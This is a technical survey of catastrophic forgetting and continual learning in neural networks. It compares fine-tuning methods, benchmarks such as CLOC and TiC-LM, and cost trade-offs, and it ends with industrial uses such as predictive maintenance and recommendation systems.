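In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They used dozens of training settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

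They found that one number predicts the damage, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the trained one. For a single prompt it is

KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over prompts from the new task, so they need no old data to compute it.

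In an invented example, a question has two correct answers that differ only in wording, and both training methods raise accuracy from 50% to 90%.

| | Correct, first wording | Correct, second wording | Wrong | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0.51 nats |
| After supervised fine-tuning on the second wording | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1.15 nats |

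For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the three terms are 0.4 log(0.4/0.72) = −0.24, 0.1 log(0.1/0.18) = −0.06 and 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, which add up to 0.51 before rounding. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely, so the two wordings keep their proportions. The supervised examples happen to use the rarer wording, so training on them shifts the model towards it, and this shift does not improve accuracy.

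Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network because running enough large models would have taken a lot of computation. The three-layer network learned to label clothing images and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different solutions were equally good. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the hidden layers explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

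Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test the cause directly. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning also caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers a model trains on, and supervised training can have the same advantage.

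### Rival explanations

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions, with and without wrong answers, and with answers from the model itself or from elsewhere. The model forgot little under both methods that used its own answers, even the one that ignored all wrong answers, and forgot more under both methods that used outside answers. This is evidence against a 2025 proposal by Song Lai and colleagues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model also learns from wrong answers, which implies that ignoring them should increase forgetting.

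Another proposal was that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding, because the usual number format in training has so few digits that very small changes are lost. With a more precise format, the same training changed weights throughout the model, which performed just as well.

Their mathematical argument supports the claim less directly than their experiments do. It shows that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the correct solution with the lowest KL divergence, but this divergence is calculated with the two models swapped in the formula. That version predicted forgetting slightly less well (93%) in the small network. They also do not know why a large divergence on the new task would harm performance on old ones.

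In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues studied a 3-billion-weight model trained on science questions. They looked for its circuit, the set of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that its answers depend on. They replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered question, and counted the head as part of the circuit if the answer changed. The original circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. After two passes through the data, the supervised model still used 59.0% of these heads, and the model trained by reinforcement learning still used 72.5%. Reinforcement learning also preserved old abilities better, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger.

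This result shows that divergence alone does not always predict forgetting, but it does not refute the rule in *RL's Razor*. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas the rule concerns divergence on the new one. Their reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model, so it came after extra training. A fair test would start supervised and reinforcement learning from the same model and compare the results at equal divergence on the new task. If that divergence determines forgetting, the two trained models should forget equally, however many of the original heads each has kept. If forgetting depends on keeping circuits intact, the model with more of its original heads should forget less.

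### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and developers often have only examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on a model's own answers without scores:

1. The student, the model being trained, answers a question.
2. The teacher, a slowly averaged copy of the same model, receives the question along with an expert's example answer.
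3. The teacher gives its own probability for each token that could have come next in the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The method relies on a language model's ability to follow an example in its prompt without further training. On a test of tool use, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems without examples in its prompt and 100% with them. With the examples, its answers had a KL divergence of 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after supervised fine-tuning. The model with examples in its prompt can therefore serve as a teacher that solves the task and stays closer to the original model than the fine-tuned model does.

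When the 7-billion-weight model learned to answer science questions, use tools and answer medical questions, in that order, it kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025, too recent to be in its pretraining data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to direct questions about these facts and to questions that rely on them indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid.

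| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The quality of the teacher explains only part of the gain. When the student imitated answers that the teacher had written in advance, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than when it trained on its own answers. This agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor* that the source of the answers matters.

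Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results also depend on the size of the model. On science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did better by 4 and 7 points. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (October 2026) adapts the method to small models. The student model may also copy phrases such as "Based on the text" when no text is there, and the method is hard to use for teaching a very different style of answering.

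### The output weights of missing tokens

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, October 2026) located much of the forgetting in the language model's output layer. This layer has a list of weights for every token in the vocabulary, called the token's output embedding, which determines the token's score. When a model trains on Korean, most English tokens never appear as the correct answer, so every step lowers their scores, just as training on fish lowers a classifier's scores for birds.

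These pushes are tiny, because the model already gives English tokens a low probability in Korean text. The usual training algorithm, Adam, makes them large. It moves each weight by roughly

η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, √v is a running estimate of the gradient's size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient always points the same way, m and √v are about equal in size and the weight moves at nearly full speed, however small the gradient is. With a gradient of 10⁻⁷ and the normal ε, the step is 91% of η. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the step is only 0.1% of η.

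Han and colleagues therefore raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer and changed nothing else. They trained eight models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured the loss on English and program code. In seven of the models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, the change reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9%. They excluded the smallest model, with 160 million weights, because its training collapsed at the normal learning rate. In most runs the models learned Korean at least as well as they did without the change, but in two of six runs the 410-million-weight model learned less and gained little protection against forgetting.

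To check that location mattered, they froze one part of the model at a time, using models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models. Freezing the same number of weights in the hidden layers removed 0.4% to 12%.

Such damage could come from continued pretraining as a method or from the vocabulary of the new data. Han and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning three models on instructions in English and in Korean. The change to ε removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting with the Korean instructions, but only 6% to 15% with the English ones, where freezing the feedforward layers removed more but also reduced learning. The vocabulary therefore determines where much of the forgetting occurs. A developer can estimate the risk by measuring the share of tokens in the old text that are rare in the new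 data. For the 410-million-weight model, that share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with program code and 63% with Korean, and forgetting was 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats respectively.

Raising ε also works alongside replay. In a model with 1 billion weights, replaying 1% of old text removed 38% of the forgetting, raising ε removed 43%, and doing both removed 74%.

### The learning rate

Two models can fit the new data equally well and still forget different amounts. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-weight models on conversations with an assistant, at several learning rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities.

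Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single training steps. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubles how far the model's internal features turn from where they were, but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Long steps therefore change the features more for the same reduction in loss.

During pretraining, by contrast, a lower learning rate makes later forgetting worse. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end, which lets the model settle where the loss curves more steeply. The same later change in the weights then raises the loss more, as the curvature formula predicts. This may explain catastrophic overtraining, a problem that Jacob Springer and colleagues described in 2025, in which models pretrained for longer forget more during fine-tuning.

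A rival explanation is that capacity is limited, so the more closely a model fits its pretraining data, the more it has to give up to fit anything else. Forgetting should then grow gradually throughout pretraining, whereas under the curvature explanation it should jump when the learning rate drops. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model whose learning rate had stayed constant for most of pretraining. The features drifted by about the same amount during fine-tuning in every version saved before the rate began to fall, then by much more in versions saved afterwards, and forgetting rose with the drift. This favours the curvature explanation, but the evidence rests only on timing, because the researchers did not pretrain otherwise identical models with and without the drop.

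They recommend the lowest learning rate for fine-tuning that still gives good results on the new task. In continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, a rate that low can make learning too slow. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model kept at the low final learning rate of its pretraining forgot the least but learned German the worst. They had to raise the rate again and then lower it, and they used replay to limit the forgetting.

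### Low-rank and sparse updates

Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only low-rank modules, learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Part of that protection may come from the usual practice of freezing the output layer rather than from low rank. Han and colleagues trained a rank-16 module on Korean in a model with about 500 million weights. The model forgot 12% less than with full fine-tuning but also learned 27% less. When they trained the output layer too, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. Raising ε for the output layer removed 91% of that forgetting.

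Low rank does seem to reduce forgetting at the high learning rates used for low-rank modules. In a model with 1.1 billion weights, full fine-tuning at such a rate with a frozen output layer caused 5.13 nats of forgetting, compared with 0.06 for the low-rank module.

Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced sparse memory fine-tuning in 2025 for models with memory layers, which hold a very large table of small vectors and look up only a few of them for each token. The method limits changes to the model by training only the vectors that the new data use often and general text uses rarely. They reported much less forgetting than with full or low-rank fine-tuning for the same amount of new knowledge. The method is a learned version of the sparse activity that keeps memories separate in the hippocampus. Most models, however, do not have memory layers. Adding experts can also give new knowledge its own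 weights.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A developer who still has the original weights can try to reverse forgetting after fine-tuning. The simplest method averages the original and fine-tuned weights, but this also weakens what the model has just learned. Abro and Tahir try to remove only the harmful part of the change. They write the change in each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength (its singular value). They assume that a few strong patterns carry the new task and that the many weak ones are noise from training. For a square matrix, they keep only the patterns whose strength is more than 2.858 times the median.

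The table compares this filter with averaging and with low-rank fine-tuning across all 14 combinations of model and task. Side gains are improvements on benchmarks the model was not trained for.

| Method | Damage undone or avoided | Side gains kept | Accuracy kept on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Averaging the weights | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, rank 16 | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

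The filter was better than averaging on six of the seven tasks for the 4-billion-weight model, which writes out its reasoning before answering. For the 3-billion-weight model, which does not, averaging was better on four tasks and tied on two. The filter also raised that model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 75.5% back to 84.0%, although the method uses no safety data.

Han and colleagues had far less success: after training on Korean, they removed the shared part of the drift from the affected output embeddings, which reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. In their account, the rest of the change had partly compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone did new damage. The two results can both be right, because Abro and Tahir filter whole weight matrices rather than one shared direction, and none of their tasks involved a new language. Running their filter on the Korean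 models would show whether it also works when the vocabulary changes.

### Lost knowledge or lost task alignment

A model can fail a test because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer applies it to that kind of question. In 2025, Junhao Zheng and colleagues called the second case spurious forgetting and described it as a loss of task alignment. Shenfeld and colleagues reported a plausible example when they trained a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on medical questions whose example answers left out the reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers shrank from an average of 4,612 tokens to 3,273, and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data kept the answers long (4,180 tokens) and raised accuracy to 43.7%. The supervised model had probably learned to cut its reasoning short, since training on correct medical answers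 is unlikely to have erased its medical knowledge.

The fall from 93.0% to 1.1% in mathematics may be a similar case, since such a near-total collapse after training on medical questions suggests that the model had changed how it answers. Abro and Tahir's filter recovered 88% of the loss, but this does not prove that the fine-tuned weights still held the knowledge, because the filter starts from the original weights and adds back only part of the change.

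Relearning is a better test of whether a model has lost knowledge or only alignment. If the knowledge is gone, the model should need about as many examples to recover it as it needed to learn it. If only the alignment is lost, a few examples should bring back the whole ability, including answers to questions that those examples do not cover. Restoring alignment would take a small number of varied prompts in the old format, whereas restoring knowledge would take the old text itself.

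## What laboratory benchmarks leave out

Most of the image results so far come from tests such as Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. These tests share several assumptions that make them easy to run but hide problems a deployed system would face.

| Assumption | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Tasks have sharp boundaries | Some methods act at the end of each task, and gradual change gives them no signal to do so |
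| Old classes never return | Everyday data often bring old classes back, which protects them without any special method |
| The images are small and tidy | A method that works on digits may fail on photographs or sounds |
| The network can make many passes through each task | New data keep arriving while a slow method trains |
| Storage is scarce but computing is free | Computing usually costs far more than storage |
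| Developers tune the settings on the whole sequence | At the start, nobody has the later data |
| Labels arrive at once | If labels take a week, the network can learn only from data at least a week old |

### Birds, sounds and handled objects

In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), Kemker, McClure and colleagues compared five methods on handwritten digits, 200 species of bird and 100 kinds of sound. For the birds and sounds, the networks received features from an already trained network instead of raw data. One test shuffled the input features in a new way for each task. Another started with half the classes and added the rest one at a time. In the third, the network learned the birds and then the sounds, or the reverse.

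The scores are average accuracies on everything learned so far, as a share of the accuracy of a network trained offline.

| Method | Shuffled features | One class at a time | Birds and sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.594 | 0.085 | 0.600 |
| EWC | 0.586 | 0.087 | 0.913 |
| PathNet (freezes a path through the network for each task) | 0.706 | – | 0.666 |
| GeppNet (replays its stored training data) | 0.284 | 0.818 | 0.275 |
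| GeppNet with a short-term memory | 0.229 | 0.790 | 0.222 |
| Fixed expansion layer (few units active at a time) | 0.234 | 0.347 | 0.453 |

The best method differed from test to test. EWC did best when a network learned two very different datasets, but it was no better than an unprotected network when classes arrived one at a time. GeppNet showed the opposite pattern, and it took 1,123 minutes to learn the bird dataset class by class, compared with 13 for EWC. Good results on digits also did not always carry over to other data. With shuffled features, EWC scored 0.746 on digits but only 0.251 on the sound dataset, below the unprotected network's 0.446.

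To see what happens when classes return, Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017), in *CORe50*, filmed 50 household objects, such as cups and scissors, as a person turned them in front of a camera. They repeated this in 11 sessions with different backgrounds and lighting, kept three sessions for testing, and presented the rest in three ways:

- **All objects in every batch.** Each of eight batches showed all 50 objects in a new session. With a carefully chosen learning rate and early stopping, plain sequential training was only modestly less accurate than training on all the data so far.
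- **New objects only.** The first batch had ten objects and each later one had five more, and no object returned. Plain sequential training completely forgot the earlier objects.
- **New and familiar objects.** Each of 79 small batches showed a few objects in one session, so objects returned only occasionally. Plain training failed here too. A simple method that froze the image features and stored each object's output weights separately reached about half the accuracy of training on all the data so far.

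Total forgetting in many class-incremental tests therefore depends partly on the rule that earlier classes never reappear. Hetherington and Seidenberg raised the same objection to the first arithmetic experiment. But the third test shows that occasional reappearances are not enough to prevent forgetting.

Sharp boundaries between tasks can also change which method performs best. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) uses Internet photographs whose subjects change gradually over the years, and GDumb, which trains a new network on the buffer alone, did worse on it than other simple methods. A likely reason is that GDumb discards the old network, which would help little with an unrelated task but a lot with a nearly identical one.

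### A stream of 39 million photographs

In 2021 Zhipeng Cai, Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun introduced a much larger test, CLOC, with 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014 in date order. The network predicts which of 712 places each photograph in a new batch comes from, and only then trains on that batch. The average accuracy of these predictions, called average online accuracy, measures how well the network keeps up with new photographs. To measure forgetting, researchers also have to test it on older ones.

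A network can reach a high online accuracy without having learned to recognize places. If a tourist uploads ten photographs of Rome in a row, a program that repeats the last correct answer gets at least nine right without processing the images. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that Cai and colleagues filtered out some of these short-term correlations, while several later studies left them in. The paper reports almost twice the best earlier accuracy on the unfiltered stream, but scores on the filtered and unfiltered streams are not comparable.

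### When the stream does not wait

A company that screens social media posts can't delay them while its network trains. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, give the example of 350,000 tweets a minute. If a method takes ten minutes to train on one minute of tweets, about 3 million more arrive in the meantime, and an outdated network has to screen them all.

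Ghunaim and colleagues ran CLOC under this condition. At each step, the network receives 128 photographs, predicts their locations, and then receives the correct locations. Plain replay trains on these photographs and 128 stored ones, and they assume that it finishes just in time for the next step. A method that needs k times as much computation can update the network only once every k steps, so it never trains on the batches in between. The table gives average online accuracy with 40,000 stored photographs.

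| Method | Relative cost | Share of the stream used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 100% | 20.3% |
| ACE (separate losses for new and stored images) | 1 | 100% | 19.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 1.33 | 75% | 18.7% |
| RWalk (a weight penalty) | 2 | 50% | 16.1% |
| PoLRS (three copies of the network, to adjust the learning rate) | 3 | 33% | 13.6% |
| Most interfered examples | 2.5 | 40% | 11.9% |
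| GSS (stores a varied set of examples) | 6 | 17% | 9.1% |

Replaying the examples most affected by interference had beaten random replay on CIFAR-10, but on this dataset it was little more than half as accurate as random replay. PoLRS, which Cai and colleagues designed for this dataset, also did badly.

Missing much of the stream only partly explains why the other methods did worse than plain replay. Ghunaim and colleagues gave plain replay extra training steps on each batch, so that it missed as many batches as the method it was compared with, and it still did better than every other method. They also slowed the stream until each method could train on all of it, and gave plain replay enough extra steps to use the same amount of computation. Plain replay then beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, replay of the most interfered examples by 11 and GSS by 17. RWalk did better than plain replay on the slow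 stream only when plain replay had a smaller computing budget.

These rankings reflect adaptation to new data more than forgetting, because they are based on online accuracy. The test also still assumes that labels arrive immediately. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studies what happens when they arrive late, using CLOC and three other time-ordered collections, including one of American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013.

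### Equal computing budgets

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, measured forgetting more directly by testing a network separately on old and new classes. They started with a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and taught it 1,000 more in 20 steps. The network could store every image, but each step allowed only 400 updates with 1,500 images each. After five steps it had 1.5 million stored images and could train on at most 600,000 of them (40%) before the next step. A further test used dated photographs of 10,788 landmarks, with 100 updates per step.

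The baseline drew stored images at random, with equal numbers from each class, and trained on them in the ordinary way. No other method consistently beat it:

- **Choosing examples.** Working out which images were most useful took half of the budget, and the result was worse than random choice.
- **Distillation.** Running the old network as well as the new one left time for 267 updates instead of 400. The best distillation methods came within about a point of the baseline on ImageNet, with 64.0% against 64.9% when classes arrived in groups. On the landmarks, distillation reached 26.4% and the baseline 35.7%.
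- **Correcting the output layer.** These corrections cost almost nothing, but none helped consistently. A network that draws evenly from all its old data has little bias towards recent classes to correct.

Training only on the newest images made the network forget the original ImageNet classes completely, so replay was still necessary.

The budget allowed slightly too few updates for distillation. Distillation got two thirds as many as the baseline, but Ghunaim and colleagues calculate that a distillation update takes only a third more computation than a plain one, which would allow three quarters. On the landmarks, that would be 75 updates per step instead of 67, a difference that is unlikely to explain a gap of 9 points. But the gap narrowed as the budget grew, from 11.4 points with 40 updates per step to 3.9 with 400, so distillation may be worthwhile for a developer with plenty of computing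 time.

A small computing budget achieves more when the network has had strong pretraining. When Prabhu and colleagues trained only the output layer, they could make three times as many updates within the same budget. This scored 23.7 points lower than training the whole network when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, but only 9.5 points lower when it had also been pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs.

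### The price of storage and the price of training

Prabhu and colleagues used prices of 2 cents a month to store a gigabyte and $3 an hour for a graphics processor. At those prices, storing the 33 gigabytes of ImageNet cost 66 cents a month, and a typical continual learning experiment on that data cost about $500, enough to store it for 63 years.

Suppose a company updates its network every month and receives a million photographs a month, which take up 100 gigabytes. One processor can train on a million photographs an hour, and each round of training makes 30 passes through its data.

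| Plan for the first year | Computing | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch every month on all photographs so far | $7,020 | $156 |
| Continue training on new photographs and an equal number of old ones, and keep them all | $2,070 | $156 |
| The same, but keep only 1% of the old photographs | $2,070 | $25 |

Continuing from the previous network saves the company $4,950. Deleting 99% of the old photographs saves another $131, but the network then has to replay the remaining few repeatedly, so restricting this company to a tiny buffer would be pointless.

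Storage can be a limit on small devices. A camera with 64 megabytes to spare can hold about 425 raw images of the size used in the REMIND experiments, or about 41,000 sets of features compressed with REMIND's method. Such a device usually has little computing power too, so a fair test would limit both storage and computation.

A tiny buffer is also a poor model of privacy constraints. A company required to delete customers' photographs after three months may keep millions of recent ones but no older ones, however useful they would be for replay. Prabhu and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks break such a rule, because they let the learning algorithm choose which old examples to keep. They add that deleting the data may not be enough, since other researchers have reconstructed many training images from a trained network alone. In that case, the law may require the network itself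 to forget, which a method that prevents forgetting would make harder. A better test would delete examples by date or at a person's request, then check both what the network can still do and what someone could extract from it.

### Keeping large models up to date

For large models trained on web data, the usual alternative to continual learning is to retrain from scratch. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Its largest dataset has 12.7 billion dated picture-caption pairs from 2014 to 2022, divided into seven yearly steps.

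Standard tests can hide a model's age. OpenAI's original CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, did about as well as newer models on the usual tests of robustness. But they did about 8% worse than the newer models at matching pictures and captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19.

The saving from continual training follows from simple arithmetic. If one update costs C, then T updates cost T × C. A model retrained from scratch on all data so far costs C the first time, 2C the second and so on, which adds up to

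C + 2C + … + TC = C × T(T + 1)/2

Retraining therefore takes (T + 1)/2 times as much computation for T updates, or 4 times as much for seven updates and 2.5 times for four. Garg and colleagues report these savings for their datasets, and the savings would grow with more frequent updates.

The table shows results for the middle of three dataset sizes. The columns for current and earlier years give the percentage of correct matches between pictures and captions.

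| Method | Relative cost | Current year | Earlier years | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 58.4 | 52.6 | 44.7 |
| New data, then averaging with the old weights | 1 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 45.8 |
| Replay with a limited store, shared equally among past years | 1 | 58.2 | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| Replay from all old data | 1 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 48.9 |
| Replay from all old data, with longer training | 1.5 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
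| Retraining from scratch each year | 4 | 58.6 | 64.3 | 53.6 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting without extra computation, and longer training brought the model within about a point of retraining on all three measures. Limiting the number of stored examples made little difference, but even the limited store held as many old examples as there were new ones in a year of data.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *TiC-LM*, with many more updates. They used 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then divided the remaining training budget equally among the later months. They chose the model's settings using only the first ten months, to avoid tuning on later data. For comparison, they retrained a model from scratch about every two years,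 seven times in all.

The table gives the loss in nats relative to a single model trained on all the months together, so lower is better. The continually trained models used 440 billion tokens each, and the seven retrained models used 1,160 billion in total, or 2.6 times as many.

| Method | Current month | Earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| New text only, with a learning rate that falls from month to month | −0.002 | 0.058 |
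| Learning without forgetting | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| EWC | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| Half new text and half old, with the falling learning rate | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Equal shares from every month so far, with the falling learning rate | 0.050 | −0.003 |
| Retraining every two years | 0.037 | −0.003 |

When half of its training text was old, the continual model matched the retrained ones on earlier months and did better on the current month, because the latest retrained model could be almost two years out of date. Giving every month an equal share worked less well because new text made up only 1% of the training by the hundredth month. The comparison favours the continual model in that, by the end, it had trained on twice as many tokens as any single retrained model. With the same number of tokens, it did slightly worse than a freshly trained one. The advantage of continual training is that it reuses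 the computation already used for earlier versions.

Replay made performance worse on some topics. Li and colleagues also tested their models on the manuals of two programming libraries and on answers from two question-and-answer sites. The scores use the same kind of scale, and each model was tested on material from around its own date.

| Method | PyTorch manual | Stack Overflow (programming) | NumPy manual | Mathematics answers |
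|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | −0.002 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| Half new text and half old | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.038 | −0.008 |
| Equal shares from every month so far | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.038 | −0.025 |
| Retraining every two years | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.008 | −0.028 |

Standard benchmarks count all forgetting as a loss, but when a model answers questions about software, forgetting how old versions worked can be useful. Replaying old web pages is also more useful for some subjects than others. NumPy dates from 1995 and mathematics hardly changes, so old pages about them remain useful. PyTorch dates from 2016, so the oldest pages contain nothing about it, and replaying them takes up training time.

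Li and colleagues suggest adapting the share of old text as training goes on. Thede and colleagues did this in 2026 by replaying the texts that a model was forgetting. That method might still replay the wrong texts. A model that has learned the new version of a command will predict the old manual less well, so the method would tend to replay the old manual. Someone would still have to decide which old text is out of date.

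### The case for simple tests

Simple benchmarks can isolate one cause at a time. Ramasesh and colleagues were able to show that moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting because they controlled how similar the tasks were. In a stream of holiday photographs, the similarity between old and new images changes along with the seasons, the cameras and the number of photographs. Even Ghunaim and colleagues had to simplify their test to explain its results, first by slowing down plain replay and then by slowing down the stream.

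Lomonaco and Maltoni also gave up some realism in CORe50 to make methods easier to compare. The most realistic test would let the network reject an object it has never seen. But accuracy would then depend on how readily the network rejects objects, so each method would have a curve of scores instead of one number.

Another argument for small tests is that they take less computing time. The experiments of Ghunaim and colleagues took more than two months of processor time, and those of Prabhu and colleagues took more than 1,500 hours. Van de Ven and colleagues could average results across 20 runs in their comparison of methods on Split MNIST, while Li and colleagues estimated the random variation of all their methods from three runs of a single method.

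This is a good defence of using simple tests to study causes, but a weaker one of using them to rank methods for practical use, because a ranking depends on how much storage, computing time and warning of new tasks each method gets.

Several laboratory findings have held up in the harder tests. Training only on new data causes forgetting at web scale too, and replay is still the most reliable protection. EWC and learning without forgetting, used without replay, help far less. In the web-text test, EWC removed about a third of the forgetting but made new learning worse, and learning without forgetting made no difference. Larger models forget slightly less, as Bethune and colleagues also found in fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues trained on new text alone, with half the token budget, the gap on earlier months was 0.079 nats for a model with 1 billion weights and 0.072 for one with 3 billion.

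The advantage of elaborate replay methods over plain replay has held up less well. Even in the small image tests, dark experience replay lost most of its lead when the buffer was large, and *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* found the same pattern in 2026.

Thede and colleagues' results on large language models suggest the opposite, but their method also has to train a specialist model first. Testing whether choosing the old text justifies that extra computation would require giving plain replay the same total amount of computation, as in the tests by Prabhu and colleagues.

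## Systems that keep learning in use

Companies that keep training a network after release usually do so in rounds. They collect new data, train the network on it, test the result and replace the version in use. A round can take minutes for a recommendation system and months for a large language model.

### Factories with a growing range of products

A factory that introduces a new product usually keeps making the old ones, so a network that predicts when its machines need maintenance has to learn the new conditions without forgetting the old ones. Factories often can't retrain the network on everything because their machines produce too much data to keep. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on this problem with maintenance data from Bosch, a German engineering company. The test is domain-incremental and covers 25 product configurations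 over five years.

Feuerriegel compared continual learning with four baselines: fine-tuning on new data, domain adaptation (adjusting a model to data unlike its training data), online learning (updating a model as observations arrive) and a separate model for every configuration. The continual learning methods made better predictions than the baselines and reduced the cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

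The cost of a wrong prediction depends on how the factory acts on it. The study therefore adds robust optimization, which chooses decisions that remain acceptable even if the predictions are somewhat wrong. In an invented example, a breakdown costs €5,000 and early service costs €600. If the model estimates a 10% risk of breakdown, waiting costs €500 on average and looks cheaper than service. But if the true risk could be as high as 15%, waiting could cost €750 on average, so a cautious planner orders the service. A model that has forgotten an old configuration estimates these risks badly, and the factory pays for breakdowns or needless service.

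Separate models for each configuration did worse, even though they can't forget. The configurations probably have enough in common for data from one to improve predictions for another. The study used real records but didn't test a system that schedules maintenance in a running plant. The 40% figure also doesn't measure how much accuracy a factory loses by not retraining on all its data. A second method, ReCL, uses the network itself as its memory buffer. According to MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, it produced large gains on data from precision machining at Bosch.

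For visual inspection, keeping the models separate may be enough. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) proposes keeping the detectors for old products fixed and adding one for each new product. The system then has to pick the right detector, because a normal cable looks defective when compared with reference images of metal nuts. Modular networks have the same selection problem, but a factory can avoid it when the product on the line is known.

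Some factories already use learning systems in daily operation. Bosch describes a test bench for anti-lock brakes in Immenstadt where a screen lights up red for defective parts, using information from what the company calls a self-learning system. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) reports on a system that has run in several car plants since 2023 and has completed over 40,000 training jobs, including backtests, which check a model against past data. Running a graphics processor constantly would cost each plant about $3,200 a month. Renting processors only when there is a job, partly at a discount, cuts this to about $760. At that price, regular retraining is affordable for plants that can keep their data.

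Software companies also sell continual learning as a product. MVTec (2025) claims that its inspection software can learn a new class from five to ten images and resists catastrophic forgetting. A buyer can check the claim about forgetting by retesting the old classes after each update.

### Recommendations and code completion

Recommendation systems change their weights much more often. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described Monolith, which trains continuously on what users do. It keeps a list of numbers for each user and each item, and every few minutes it sends the recently changed lists to the system in use. The rest of the network changes more slowly, so Monolith sends it less often. Engineers can restore the model from regular saved copies after a failure, but it loses what it has learned since the last copy. Monolith does little to protect old knowledge,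 and even deletes the entries of inactive users and items. This suits its purpose, because last year's trends are a poor guide to what people want to watch today.

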